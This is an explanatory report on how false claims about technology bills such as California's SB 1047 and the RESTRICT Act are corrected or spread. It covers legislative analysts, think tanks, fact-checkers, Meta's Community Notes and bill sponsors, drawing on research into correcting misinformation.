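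Analysts have good reasons to be cautious. They work for members of both parties, and a blunt verdict on a popular claim can look like taking sides. In 2025 Republican leaders attacked the CBO for estimating that the tax and spending bill, which had once included the moratorium on state AI laws, would add trillions of dollars to deficits. An office whose budget depends on legislators may prefer to print both sides' arguments, as the Assembly's staff did with the warning about criminal liability.

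Legislative analysts write long, cautious documents, which also leaves other people to publicize their findings. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that opposed the child abuse proposal, hosts a copy of the EPRS study. Campaigners have little reason to pass on findings that hurt their case.

Legislatures can also weaken these offices by cutting their budgets, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting the GAO's budget by almost half, but Congress kept it about the same. That May, President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, whose library includes CRS, and some lawmakers worried about the independence of CRS, which answers their confidential questions. In November the CBO disclosed a breach of its computer systems.

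Bills written with AI are a newer problem. The House Office of Legislative Counsel, which turns members' ideas into legal text, now receives drafts that congressional staff and outside groups produced with chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Politico investigation based on interviews with eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. One person who had advised the office on AI said its lawyers spent longer fixing these drafts than they would have spent writing the bills themselves. Four congressional staffers said using AI to draft bills was becoming routine.

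The office was already busy. In the 2023–2024 Congress, it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. With the 78 attorneys it had in 2025, that would be about 330 bills and amendments per attorney each year. The number of attorneys has risen 59% since the 2019–2020 Congress, but their average experience has fallen 22%, and more than half have worked there for less than ten years.

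These figures do not measure the effect of AI, because they mostly cover work done before the drafting that Politico described. The evidence that AI has made the job slower comes from interviews, several of them anonymous. Better models may make fewer mistakes, and the lawyers could use them to check drafts.

Lawyers who are busy fixing bad drafts have less time to notice clauses that can be read in two ways, such as the shutdown clause in SB 1047.

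## Do think tanks correct false claims or supply them?

Legislative analysts mostly leave it to others to publicize their findings. Think tanks are well placed to do so because they can publish while people are still debating a bill, and their staff don't have to please members of both parties. Some have corrected false claims about technology laws, while others have supplied misleading ones, usually by presenting one side of an open question as a correction of the other.

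### Three rebuttals

In September 2024 Brookings answered opponents of California's SB 1047. ITIF's *The FCC's "Ten Facts About Net Neutrality Protections" Are Actually Myths* (2023) attacked a fact sheet giving the FCC's reasons for bringing back Title II regulation of broadband. Free Press' *Trump FCC's Net Neutrality Argument Rests on a Weak Foundation* (2017) replied to Ajit Pai's claim that Title II had reduced investment. Free Press is more an advocacy group than a think tank, but it publishes the same kind of research.

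| | Brookings | ITIF | Free Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it quotes | The bill's wording | Phrases from the FCC's fact sheet, but not the proposed rule | Seven company executives |
| Versions and dates | Names the versions of 16 May and 20 June | Uses the 2015 rules as a guide to the new proposal | Dates the executives' statements |
| Main concession | One of four disputed claims is ambiguous | One of the ten "myths" is true | Regulation sometimes affects investment |
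| Funding note in the article | One general line about a "diverse array of funders" | None | None |

The Brookings article, by Joshua Turner and Nicol Turner Lee, is the most careful of the three. On Fei-Fei Li's claim that the shutdown rule would end open-source AI, they set out both the wording that supported her and the wording that didn't. They also acknowledged a real fault in the bill's earlier May version, which would have let a developer alter someone else's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it.

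But they examined only the opponents' claims. They quoted Scott Wiener's July letter approvingly on perjury without mentioning that it misdescribed when the Attorney General could sue. Their list of misunderstandings included Chamber of Progress's complaint that the bill exposed "new model developers" to severe penalties and demanded substantial upfront investment. The complaint was partly a forecast, and a fair one for any new developer large enough to be covered.

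Free Press was answering a claim about how companies behave, which the text of the rules could not settle. It sensibly looked at what executives had told investors, since misleading investors can get a company into legal trouble. Three of the seven executives, from Comcast, Charter and Cincinnati Bell, said after the FCC's vote that Title II had made little or no difference. The other four statements are weaker evidence. T-Mobile's chief executive was making a prediction before the vote. Frontier's said only that her company was used to Title II, AT&T's hoped the FCC would keep its word about not regulating prices, and Mediacom's complained of "heavy-handed and unfair regulatory burdens". None of them compared what the company had spent with what it would have spent without Title II.

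Free Press concluded that Pai was either ignorant or hiding his agenda behind lies. It left out the possibility that he believed the industry's figures, which economists were still arguing about.

### How a forecast becomes a "myth"

ITIF called all ten of the FCC's "facts" myths, although several were arguments and ITIF agreed with some of them. It wrote that the first, that broadband is essential, "isn't so much wrong as it is a non sequitur". On the fourth, that comparisons between American and European broadband are invalid, ITIF pointed out that it had made the same argument in a report, but it still compared the two. It called the tenth, that the FCC was also working on other things, "actually true".

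The fifth point comes closest to a factual correction. The FCC said it needed Title II to oversee broadband outages, and ITIF replied that the agency already collected outage reports from internet phone services, which Title II doesn't cover. Most of the other answers are predictions or opinions. For example, when the FCC claimed that its proposal was targeted, ITIF warned that a later commission might regulate prices, which didn't make the claim false.

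ITIF also listed as a myth the claim that Title II regulation was legal. The 2025 ruling supported ITIF's doubts, but in 2023 the question was still disputed, and the most recent ruling at the time, as ITIF acknowledged, favored the FCC.

The FCC had said in its fact sheet that it was a myth that Title II would reduce investment. ITIF called the FCC's position a myth, citing a loss of $160 billion to $210 billion from what it described as the best study, which it did not name. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, another think tank, gave a similar estimate of $150 billion to $200 billion, according to Next TV's *Phoenix Center*. Ford counted losses starting in 2010, when the FCC first proposed Title II, five years before it adopted the rules.

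Ford compares investment in telecommunications with investment in other industries that had followed a similar path before 2010, and attributes the gap that opened afterwards to Title II. In a 2018 paper he estimated that Title II had reduced investment by about 20%. In April 2024 FCC staff repeated the calculation with revised government data and got a fall of 6.2%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 10%. Ford's reply, *In Response to the FCC…* (2024), objected that the staff had kept his old comparison industries, which no longer matched telecommunications in the new data. With five new comparison industries, he got a fall of about 17%.

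The estimate therefore nearly triples depending on which industries the economist picks. Ford found an even larger gap when he extended the data to 2022 and concluded that the effects of Title II were getting worse. But Title II had stopped applying to broadband in June 2018. Companies may still have feared its return, or something else may have been holding investment down. Neither the FCC nor ITIF had grounds to call the other's position a myth.

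Myth-and-fact sheets encourage this mistake because their headings have room only for a verdict. Writers also have a reason to include arguments alongside errors, since a longer list looks more thorough. One way to check an entry is to ask which document would prove the "myth" false. The bill's definition of a covered model disproves the claim that SB 1047 covered ordinary startups, but no document could disprove a claim about future investment.

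### Who pays, and who says so

American think tanks and trade groups file public tax returns each year, but the public copies normally leave out donors' names, so readers depend on what each organization chooses to disclose. Trade groups get much of their money from member companies, so their interests are usually easier to guess than a think tank's.

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, without amounts. They include AT&T, Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon, as well as CTIA and NCTA, the wireless and cable trade groups. A phone company can therefore support ITIF both directly and through its trade group. These companies had an obvious interest in ITIF's argument against Title II, but the list is recent and doesn't show who gave in 2023. It also includes Anthropic and Meta, which disagreed about SB 1047, so it would be a poor guide to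 ITIF's views on AI.

Free Press, which opposed the broadband companies, is funded differently. Free Press' *Financials* says the group takes no money from business, government or political parties and relies on foundations and individuals. Grantable's *Free Press*, a database built from tax filings, records $24.5 million in grants between 2018 and 2025, of which $6.7 million came from the Ford Foundation. Taking no business money removes the most obvious conflict of interest in a fight with phone companies. But foundations tend to support groups whose aims they share, and Free Press had its own reasons to find that the 2015 rules were working, because it had campaigned for them.

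The Brookings article criticized opponents of SB 1047, a bill that Google also opposed, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, was one of four donors that gave Brookings $2 million or more in the second half of 2023 (Brookings, 2024). This is some evidence that the donor did not dictate the article's conclusions, although Turner and Turner Lee attributed the errors to Li, Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and Chamber of Progress, not to Google.

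Gifts and grants provide more than 80% of Brookings' revenue, according to its *Donor FAQs* (2023). Brookings groups donors into bands by size of gift and does not let companies or governments stay anonymous. A later donor list (Brookings, 2026) states that policy and puts Amazon and Google.org between $500,000 and $999,999. The lists don't show whether a technology company paid for work on technology policy.

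Some think tanks make it easier to find out who funds their work. Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs Program* lists that program's donors, including Facebook, Amazon Web Services and several governments, but not the amounts they gave. Niskanen Center's *Funding Sources* (2025) gives the donor, dates, amount and department, such as $400,000 from the Hewlett Foundation for climate work over two years, though Niskanen still allows donors to stay anonymous to the public. Including the same details at the foot of a rebuttal would be more useful, since few readers look for a donor list.

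### Whom do lawmakers and their staff trust?

In 2019, the Public Affairs Council, an association of lobbying and public affairs professionals, published a survey of 173 congressional staffers and federal employees. According to Associations Now's *Associations, Think Tanks Have a Leg Up in Advocacy Game* (2019), 79% said they trusted political information from think tanks, and 80% trusted trade associations. Trust was higher for official sources, at 90% for the Government Accountability Office and 88% for the Congressional Research Service. Only 61% trusted lobbyists, although trade associations employ many of them. The survey was small, and its publisher had an interest in showing that associations are credible.

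Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed senior congressional staff and found that those who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had a more distorted picture of their constituents' opinions. The groups may have misled them, or staff who already had mistaken ideas may have preferred those groups.

The political scientist E. J. Fagan studied four think tanks closely tied to a party: the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute on the right, and the Center for American Progress and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities on the left. He described them as substitute staff for legislators in an interview with Grossmann (2024), *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*. Albert (2025) similarly found in *Partisan Policy Networks* that such groups give sympathetic members ideas, research and talking points that Congress lacks the resources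 to produce.

Fagan's account of Heritage's origins explains how the think tank differs from a university. In the early 1970s the American Enterprise Institute published a study of subsidies for supersonic passenger jets about a week after Congress had voted on them. Two conservative congressional aides asked why the study hadn't come out earlier, and the institute's president replied that he wasn't trying to influence the vote. The aides helped found Heritage in 1973 to produce research in time for votes.

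Fagan also compared the four groups' estimates with those of neutral experts. Estimates from Heritage and the Center for American Progress regularly differed from the experts' in ways that favored each group's politics, and the American Enterprise Institute had a mixed record. In one case, Heritage estimated the cost of a climate bill by assuming that wind and solar power would be no cheaper in 2020 than in 2010. Fagan recalled that this made their assumed cost about eight times too high. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities never disagreed with the neutral experts in the cases he checked. It accepted their numbers but argued about who would be hurt, which Fagan considers healthy for a democracy.

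Fagan's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* showed that committees call more witnesses from these groups on issues that divide the parties. Fagan blames the groups for part of that division, but legislators who already disagree also have more use for partisan experts. His findings may not apply to technology bills, because the four groups he studied did little work on science and technology.

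### Do the parties cite the same research?

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, April 2025) examined about 49,000 documents from congressional committees and 191,000 from 121 ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific papers as those from Republican-controlled ones. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones.

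The two sides also had only 5% to 6% of their cited papers in common, compared with the 12% to 13% expected if party made no difference. For example, Furnas and colleagues compared two reports on the minimum wage. The left-leaning Urban Institute cited several papers on how the effects are distributed, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on jobs. The reports cited 62 papers in total and had one in common. Each report could be entirely accurate and still mislead someone who read only that one.

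Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and other political professionals. Among Democrats, 96.0% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republicans.

Citing more papers doesn't make a document more accurate, and Furnas and colleagues did not check whether the documents described the papers correctly. They left out centrist think tanks. Their committee documents were mostly hearing transcripts and witness statements, so many of the citations came from witnesses, not legislators. They acknowledged support from two progressive organizations, Data for Progress and Tides Advocacy, and from the Sloan and Peter G. Peterson foundations. Their data and code are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

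Left-leaning think tanks look less open than right-leaning ones on another measure. In their draft paper *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones. Right-leaning think tanks cited their own side a little more than twice as often as the other.

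Papers that both parties cite are rare but influential. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that think tank documents citing them received about 37% more citations from other policy documents, after allowing for differences such as topic and year. This may be because better documents cite better research. In computer science, the field closest to AI bills, the overlap between the papers each party cited was only 20% to 25% of what chance would produce.

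### What happens when researchers write to legislators?

University researchers can also send their work straight to lawmakers. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, tested this with state legislators on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. They randomly assigned 3,034 legislators to an intervention called SCOPE and 1,016 to a control group. Over about a year, the SCOPE legislators and their staff received up to 75 short emails, while the control group received none of them. Each email came from a named researcher and linked to a fact sheet of one or two pages. Legislators and staff could reply with questions or ask for a meeting, and each mailing led to about two substantial exchanges on average.

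Scott and colleagues then counted the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 that contained any of roughly 200 research phrases. The SCOPE group wrote 24% more of these posts than the control group, after adjusting for how professional each state's legislature was. The absolute difference was small. Over 16 months, legislators in the control group wrote an average of 1.36 such posts and those in the SCOPE group 1.59. About 70% of all the legislators wrote none, and the emails had no clear effect on whether a legislator wrote any.

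The SCOPE group also wrote 67% more posts that mentioned data or analysis and 28% more that used research concepts such as risk factors, but fewer about producing new research. The figure in the paper's summary is 31% fewer, but the results table gives a ratio of 0.31 to the control group, which means 69% fewer.

Scott and colleagues did not assess accuracy, so a post that misquoted a study would have counted the same as one that quoted it correctly. They did not measure votes or bills either. Because the control group had no contact, the trial also can't show whether the fact sheets would have done as well without the personal exchanges. *Lessons learned*, a newsletter for health communicators from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, nevertheless ran a headline saying that timely briefs "supercharge" legislators' use of research language.

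Scott and colleagues warn against applying their results to other topics. The legislators on health committees had an urgent reason to want research in 2020, and their staff had helped choose the topics. A researcher who wrote to legislators about a disputed clause in an AI bill would be competing with lobbyists, and the legislators might not want to hear what the researcher had to say.

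## Do fact-checks and explainer journalism work in time?

Fact-checkers usually wait until a claim has spread far enough to be worth checking, and by then legislators may have decided how to vote. Reporters can start writing explainers earlier, but only if an editor expects readers to care about the bill. Researchers, by contrast, can choose when to write to legislators.

### How fact-checkers choose what to check

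Large fact-checking outlets publish their criteria for choosing which statements to check, and *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) quotes those of two outlets. The Washington Post looked for statements that were "newsworthy or concern issues of importance". Pagella Politica, the main Italian fact-checker, picks statements by how much attention they get in the media and political debate, and tries not to concentrate on one politician or party.

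Those rules are sensible for a small staff, but a claim about an obscure bill doesn't meet them until it goes viral. The claim about VPNs and the RESTRICT Act qualified because it had spread widely on Instagram. The unsigned documents about extremists and California's AB 375 could not have qualified, because lobbyists had given them only to senators.

Claims about bills are also hard to check. Lead Stories needed three law academics to reach its partial verdict on the RESTRICT Act. A fake photograph usually takes less effort to check, and the verdict is usually clearer. On PolitiFact's *Artificial intelligence* page, which covers deceptive AI-generated content online, 75 of the 83 ratings are False or Pants on Fire, the lowest grade. One exception was a claim about a bill. On 22 July 2026, Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, claimed that the state's Senate Bill 484 "ensures"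 data centers will not raise utility rates. PolitiFact rated this Half True on 7 August, 16 days later.

State legislatures get the least attention from fact-checkers, although much American technology law comes from them. PolitiFact has editions for 11 states, but not for Vermont, where small businesses feared lawsuits under H.121. Even a local edition may rarely check legislators. In *The Effects of Fact-Checking Threat*, Nyhan and Reifler (2013) followed 1,169 legislators during the last eleven weeks of the 2012 campaign, in nine states that had PolitiFact affiliates. PolitiFact rated only 23 of them, and none in Florida, Ohio or Virginia, where the presidential race was closest.

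The political scientist Emily Thorson argues in *Evidence-based recommendations for journalists* that journalists have given too much attention to false beliefs about politicians, such as the belief that Barack Obama was born abroad, and too little to false beliefs about policies.

### When the checks appeared

The table below compares the dates of some prominent fact-checks with the dates of the decisions. It includes one claim from outside technology, the "death panel" rumor about the US health reform of 2009–10, because researchers have tested corrections of it in experiments.

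| Claim | Fact-check or explainer | Decision | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health reform would create "death panels" | PolitiFact, 10 August 2009 | Congress passed the law in March 2010 | Seven months before |
| Net neutrality rules would let the government set prices | PolitiFact, late 2014 | FCC adopted the rules in February 2015 | Two to three months before |
| Anyone could buy lawmakers' browsing histories | Techdirt, 29 March 2017 | House voted on 28 March; Trump signed on 3 April | A day after the vote |
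| Title II cut broadband investment | Center for Public Integrity, 2018 | FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 | After |
| The RESTRICT Act would jail VPN users | Reason, 29 March 2023 | None; the bill expired in January 2025 | No vote to inform |
| SB 1047 would jail developers who failed to foresee misuse | The Markup, 12 August 2024 | Committee amended the bill on 15 August | Three days before |
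| Several claims about SB 1047 | Brookings, 27 September 2024 | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September | Two days before |

Most of these checks came before the final decision, but that is a generous standard because legislators settle many details in committee, weeks before the last vote. Brookings published its careful article on SB 1047 after the Legislature had already rewritten or removed the clauses that people had misread most, so it could inform only Newsom's decision. The table also leaves out claims that nobody checked, so it overstates how quickly journalists respond.

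Nor is an early check enough. PolitiFact answered the "death panel" claim within three days, and the rumor outlived the debate by years.

### What an explainer can add

A fact-check starts from a false claim, but an explainer can also cover parts of a bill that the public argument has mostly ignored. The Markup's article on SB 1047, which quotes interviews with the California news organization CalMatters, listed the bill's main parts, including protection for employees who report dangers. It pointed out that Google, Meta and Microsoft had hardly mentioned that protection in their long letters to lawmakers. Someone who had read only the arguments over jail and startups might not have known that the bill protected whistleblowers.

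The article also dealt with the jail claim well, quoting Y Combinator's letter and tracing its wording to the perjury clause. But by then the letter had been public for more than seven weeks, and the committee was due to decide that Thursday, which left readers little time to ask their representatives about it.

The Markup also made a small error, writing that the bill covered systems that cost more than $100 million "or" exceeded a certain amount of computing power. A newly trained model had to pass both thresholds. Under The Markup's wording, a cheap model trained on very efficient chips would have been covered, which was close to the claim about startups that the article was answering.

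CalMatters helps less visibly by publishing hearing transcripts and official bill digests, which show what Wiener told a committee or when the word "perjury" was dropped from the bill. Few people will check them, but other reporters can, instead of relying on the two sides' summaries.

### Correcting the "death panel" rumor

The House health bill would have required Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, to pay for voluntary counseling about end-of-life care. On 7 August 2009 Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, wrote on Facebook that a "death panel" of bureaucrats would decide whether people like her parents and her baby with Down syndrome were "worthy of health care". PolitiFact's staff read more than 1,000 pages of the bill and its committee versions and found no such panel, according to Splinter's *Why it's so damn hard to stop a rumor*.

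Within a week, 86% of Americans had heard the claim and 30% believed it. In July 2010, after the law had passed, a different pollster found that 33% believed it. In early 2011 the Obama administration withdrew Medicare funding for the counseling, and the rumor may have contributed to that decision.

Two sets of experiments tested whether a better correction would have helped. Both took place after Congress passed the law, so they measured opinions of an existing law and cannot show whether a correction would have changed any votes.

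In the first, *The Hazards of Correcting Myths about Health Care Reform*, Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel showed 948 people a mock news story in March 2011 about Palin's claim. Some, chosen at random, also read a final paragraph with nonpartisan experts' view that she was wrong and a description of what the bill contained. Before reading the story, everyone rated Palin from 0 to 100 and answered five questions about politics, such as how long a senator's term is.

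The correction made people who knew little about politics less likely to believe in death panels and less likely to disapprove strongly of the law, even if they liked Palin. It also worked on people who knew a lot about politics and disliked her. But knowledgeable people who rated her above about 79 became more likely to believe the rumor, and those who liked her most became more opposed to the law.

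This last result made the study famous, but it is the weakest part. Only 19% of the participants got four or more questions right, and far fewer of them can also have admired Palin greatly, since her average rating was 35 out of 100. The estimate for this group comes from a statistical model fitted to the whole sample. Most later experiments on other topics have found no backfire, so fear of it is a poor reason to leave a false claim unanswered.

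In the second set, *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky 2015) tested who should deliver the correction. In May 2010, Berinsky divided about 1,600 people into five groups. One read nothing, one read a story with the rumor alone, and one read the rumor with a correction from the American Medical Association and AARP, a group for older Americans. The other two read the rumor, that correction and a quotation from either a Democrat or a Republican who had helped draft the counseling provision. The Republican was the unlikely source because his party had the most to gain from the rumor.

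Among people who read nothing, 50% rejected the rumor, compared with 58% of those who read the Republican's correction. For each of the three corrections, the share rejecting the rumor was about ten points higher than among people who read the rumor alone. Among the 876 people who passed two attention checks, the Republican's correction worked best for both Republicans and Democrats. Its lead over the other two corrections was small enough to be due to chance, so the idea that corrections from unlikely sources work better is promising but unproven.

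The gains had mostly disappeared when Berinsky asked the careful readers again about a week later. He thinks people forget the details of a correction but remember the rumor, which then seems true because it is familiar. To test this, he ran a second experiment in October 2010 in which some readers had to go over quotations containing the rumor. This seemed to make those who had read the rumor without a correction less likely to reject it, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It made no clear difference among those who had also read the correction. Quoting a false claim therefore seems safe if the correction also gives the true account.

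Berinsky's result suggests that reporters missed an opportunity over SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz, the bill's most active opponent, had conceded in its letter of 2 August that perjury requires purposeful conduct, so reporters could have quoted the letter against the jail claim. Ten days later, The Markup instead attributed the objection to Wiener, whom opponents of the bill had reason to distrust.

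### Changing beliefs and changing support

People can accept a correction and still oppose the bill. In Berinsky's first experiment, 51% of careful readers who saw no story supported the health reforms, compared with 42% of those who read the rumor alone. Adding a correction from a nonpartisan or Republican source raised support modestly. Adding a Democrat's correction helped people reject the rumor but produced the lowest support of any group, perhaps because the quotation reminded them that the law was the Democrats'.

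Wider research suggests that fact-checks can correct false beliefs. Nathan Walter and colleagues pooled 30 studies with about 21,000 participants in *Fact-Checking: A Meta-Analysis of What Works and for Whom* (2020). On average, fact-checks moved political beliefs toward the truth by about 0.3 standard deviations, a modest effect. They worked less well when they used a truth scale or refuted only part of a claim. Fact-checks of claims about bills may therefore be less effective, since many of these claims are partly right and PolitiFact rates claims on a truth scale. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (2023), Coppock, Gross and colleagues ran eight experiments during the 2020 US election and again found that corrections reduced false beliefs.

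Thorson's work is more encouraging about whether corrections change support for a policy. In the book *The Invented State*, she finds that people who learn how Social Security, refugee policy or cash assistance for poor families works become more favorable to that policy. They can recall the corrections up to a month later, according to Maxwell School's *Emily Thorson Discusses the Impact of Policy Misinformation*. Her results may differ from Berinsky's because the two were correcting different kinds of mistake. Thorson found that news stories rarely explain existing policies, so people work out the details for themselves and often get them wrong. Nobody is campaigning to make them believe that refugees face no background checks, for example, in quite the way that opponents campaigned on death panels.

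A bill usually has organized opponents, and its text may change after a correction is published. The introduction to the Niskanen Center's interview with Thorson, *The impact of policy misinformation*, suggests that correcting beliefs about current policy could be easier than intervening in a partisan argument about a proposal. For technology bills, that would mean explaining existing law before the argument starts. A 2016 article on what internet providers sell to advertisers, and on what section 222 of the Communications Act already restricted, might have kept some people from later giving money to buy lawmakers' browsing histories.

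A correction succeeds if readers base their support or opposition on what the bill says. Someone who learns that SB 1047 would not have jailed honest developers can still reasonably oppose it because of the cost of audits.

In *Misperceptions about Refugee Policy*, Thorson and Abdelaaty (2022) found that large numbers of Americans were wrong about both how refugee policy works and what its effects are. Researchers can measure the effects of an existing policy, but the effects of a bill can only be predicted, so a journalist writing about one can confidently correct only mistakes about what it says.

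### Does the threat of a fact-check make politicians careful?

A fact-check that changes few voters' minds could still be useful if it makes politicians more careful. After tracing false claims about the Clinton and Obama health plans, Nyhan concluded that damaging the reputations of dishonest politicians might work better than trying to correct the public. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) provides some evidence that fact-checks can do this. In its three studies on abortion, fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate and lowered their opinion of politicians who had spread the misinformation.

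In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested whether politicians respond to fact-checking, using the same 1,169 legislators during the 2012 campaign. They sent about a third of them three letters warning that a negative rating could hurt their reputation and their chances of re-election, with examples of Pants on Fire ratings. Another third received letters saying only that researchers were studying politicians' accuracy, and the rest received nothing. They then counted the legislators whom PolitiFact rated Half True or worse, or whose accuracy someone questioned in the news.

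| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 392 | 777 |
| Half True or worse from PolitiFact | 4 | 14 |
| Accuracy questioned in the news | 1 | 8 |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warnings appear to have halved the risk, but the result rests on only 27 legislators. If the letters had done nothing, about nine of the 27 would have been expected in the warned group, and five were. The 2013 report on the same experiment counted 25, with rates of 1.0% for warned legislators and 2.7% for the others, so a couple of cases noticeably change the size of the effect.

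Nyhan and Reifler also used one-sided tests, which look only for an effect in the predicted direction. Their main analysis gave a probability of 0.028 that chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable. A more cautious two-sided test would double that to about 0.056, just over the usual limit of 0.05. A simpler one-sided test on the raw counts gave a probability just under 0.07, which is above the limit even without doubling.

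The outcome is also an indirect measure of honesty, because a legislator can make false statements all autumn without any reporter noticing, and the researchers did not read everything the legislators said. They did check whether the warned legislators were speaking less, and found no sign of it. All nine legislatures were out of session, so the experiment mainly covers campaign claims and does not show whether a warning would restrain a legislator debating a current bill.

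In *Fact-checking as a deterrent?* (2023), Siyuan Ma, Daniel Bergan and colleagues later tested the same idea with politicians' posts on Twitter and found only limited evidence that fact-checking deterred politicians from sharing misinformation. The original result is therefore weak evidence on its own.

The newest experiment is stronger in one respect, because it used real fact-checks instead of warnings. Over ten weeks in 2021, Mattozzi and colleagues had Pagella Politica check one false statement a week by a member of the Italian parliament, picking both the politician and the statement at random. Pagella Politica tagged the politician on Twitter, and the researchers bought video ads around the parliament building so that other members would know about the checks. They compared the 10 fact-checked politicians with the other 45 in the sample, using all their statements reported by Italy's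 main news agencies.

The fact-checked politicians made fewer false statements for up to eight weeks. Part of that drop would probably have happened without the fact-checks. Politicians could be picked for checking only after making a false statement, and those who were eligible but not picked also made fewer afterwards, though their drop was less than half as large. With only 10 politicians checked, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

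They made no more true statements than before, however, and a larger share of what they said was too vague to check. Similarly, a senator corrected by a fact-checker for saying that a bill jails programmers might switch to saying that it "threatens innovation". This would be an improvement, because listeners would no longer be told something false about the text, but fact-checkers could do nothing about the new statement even if it left the same impression.

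Politicians at least notice fact-checks. According to the American Press Institute, members of Congress cited them 80 times in floor speeches and debates in 2013 and 2014. Some of these citations were attacks on opponents, which is one way a fact-check can reach a chamber before a vote.

### Fewer fact-checkers, and what has replaced them

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a university research center, counted 437 fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). In 2025, more than 30 projects stopped and 10 started. The United States had 61 at the end of that year, four fewer than a year before. The Washington Post's Fact Checker column ended after its writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025, and the paper did not replace him.

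The number of projects is still more than twice as high as ten years ago, and most of them have survived. Funding is the bigger worry. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organizations in 71 countries. Of those that answered, 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year.

Fact-checkers are also covering fewer subjects. The share that checked any claims about technology fell from 58.4% in 2024 to 43.1% in 2025. Every other subject declined too, so fact-checkers were not judging technology to be less important. But a smaller staff has to choose between claims, and is unlikely to check one about a clause in a state AI bill before an election rumor.

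Some new projects could help check claims about state bills. Local newsrooms, including CT Mirror in Connecticut and San José Spotlight in California, have joined Gigafact, which publishes "fact briefs" that answer a question with yes or no. That format would suit the question of whether SB 1047 applied to a startup spending $1 million on computing, but not questions about the shutdown clause, on which competent readers disagreed.

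Much of the financial trouble comes from Meta, which pays independent fact-checkers to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2025 it announced that it would end the program in the United States. The program continues elsewhere, and in 2025 it provided 34.3% of the average surveyed organization's revenue, down from 45.5% a year earlier. Meta says it wants Community Notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

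Under Community Notes, volunteers write the corrections, and Meta shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. In September 2026, the company began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries. It reported that the American version had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculated that this is 0.036 notes per contributor. The ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people who sign up to any volunteer project do little, but the number of contributors is still a poor measure of how much gets corrected.

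Meta also said that its notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks used to. But in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts debunked by the American bureau of the news agency AFP since April 2025 carried a note. The figure was 20.5% on X, which has had such a system for longer. Volunteers on both platforms may be correcting other false posts that AFP never looked at.

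Neither set of figures covers claims about bills specifically. Notes need agreement between people who usually disagree, so they probably wouldn't appear on the claims that divide the parties most, such as a claim about a privacy bill's effect on lawsuits. An error that neither party has adopted, such as a wrong maximum sentence, might get a note quickly if a volunteer had read the bill.

The volunteers also need sources to cite. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its content decisions, urged the company not to treat the notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. If fewer organizations check claims about technology bills, volunteers will have fewer reliable pages to link to.

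## Can sponsors, governments or courts stop false claims about a bill?

Changing a bill's text has worked better against false claims than government spending to publicize its own account of the proposal, or laws against some kinds of lying. The bill's sponsor can change the text, which fact-checkers and volunteers can only comment on.

### Changing the clause

Scott Wiener said SB 1047's shutdown rule did not apply to open-source models, but his assurance did not settle the argument. After the Legislature added the words "controlled by a developer" to the bill, skeptics could check his claim without trusting him.

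A sponsor can also add a rule of construction, a sentence that rules out certain readings of a law. The TikTok law that Congress passed in April 2024 states that nothing in it authorizes the Attorney General to act against an individual user of a banned app. If the RESTRICT Act had included a similar sentence covering both its criminal and civil penalties, the claim that it could be used to jail VPN users would have been plainly false instead of a disputed reading. The sponsors would have given up little by adding one, since they denied wanting to prosecute ordinary users.

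Amending a bill to stop a false claim works only if the bill is advancing and the sponsor's colleagues agree to the change. Senator Warner talked about amendments in July 2023, but the bill expired without them. Amendments also can't stop a claim that isn't based on any clause, such as the story that Bernie Sanders's bill was drafted in London.

Sponsors who reply to false claims with statements have a different problem, which is that everyone knows they want the bill to pass. Reporters tend to put "Wiener says" before facts that anyone could look up, which makes the facts sound like one side's opinion. Sponsors partly deserve this, because Warner's office misdescribed the RESTRICT Act's penalties, and Wiener was wrong in July 2024 about when the Attorney General could sue.

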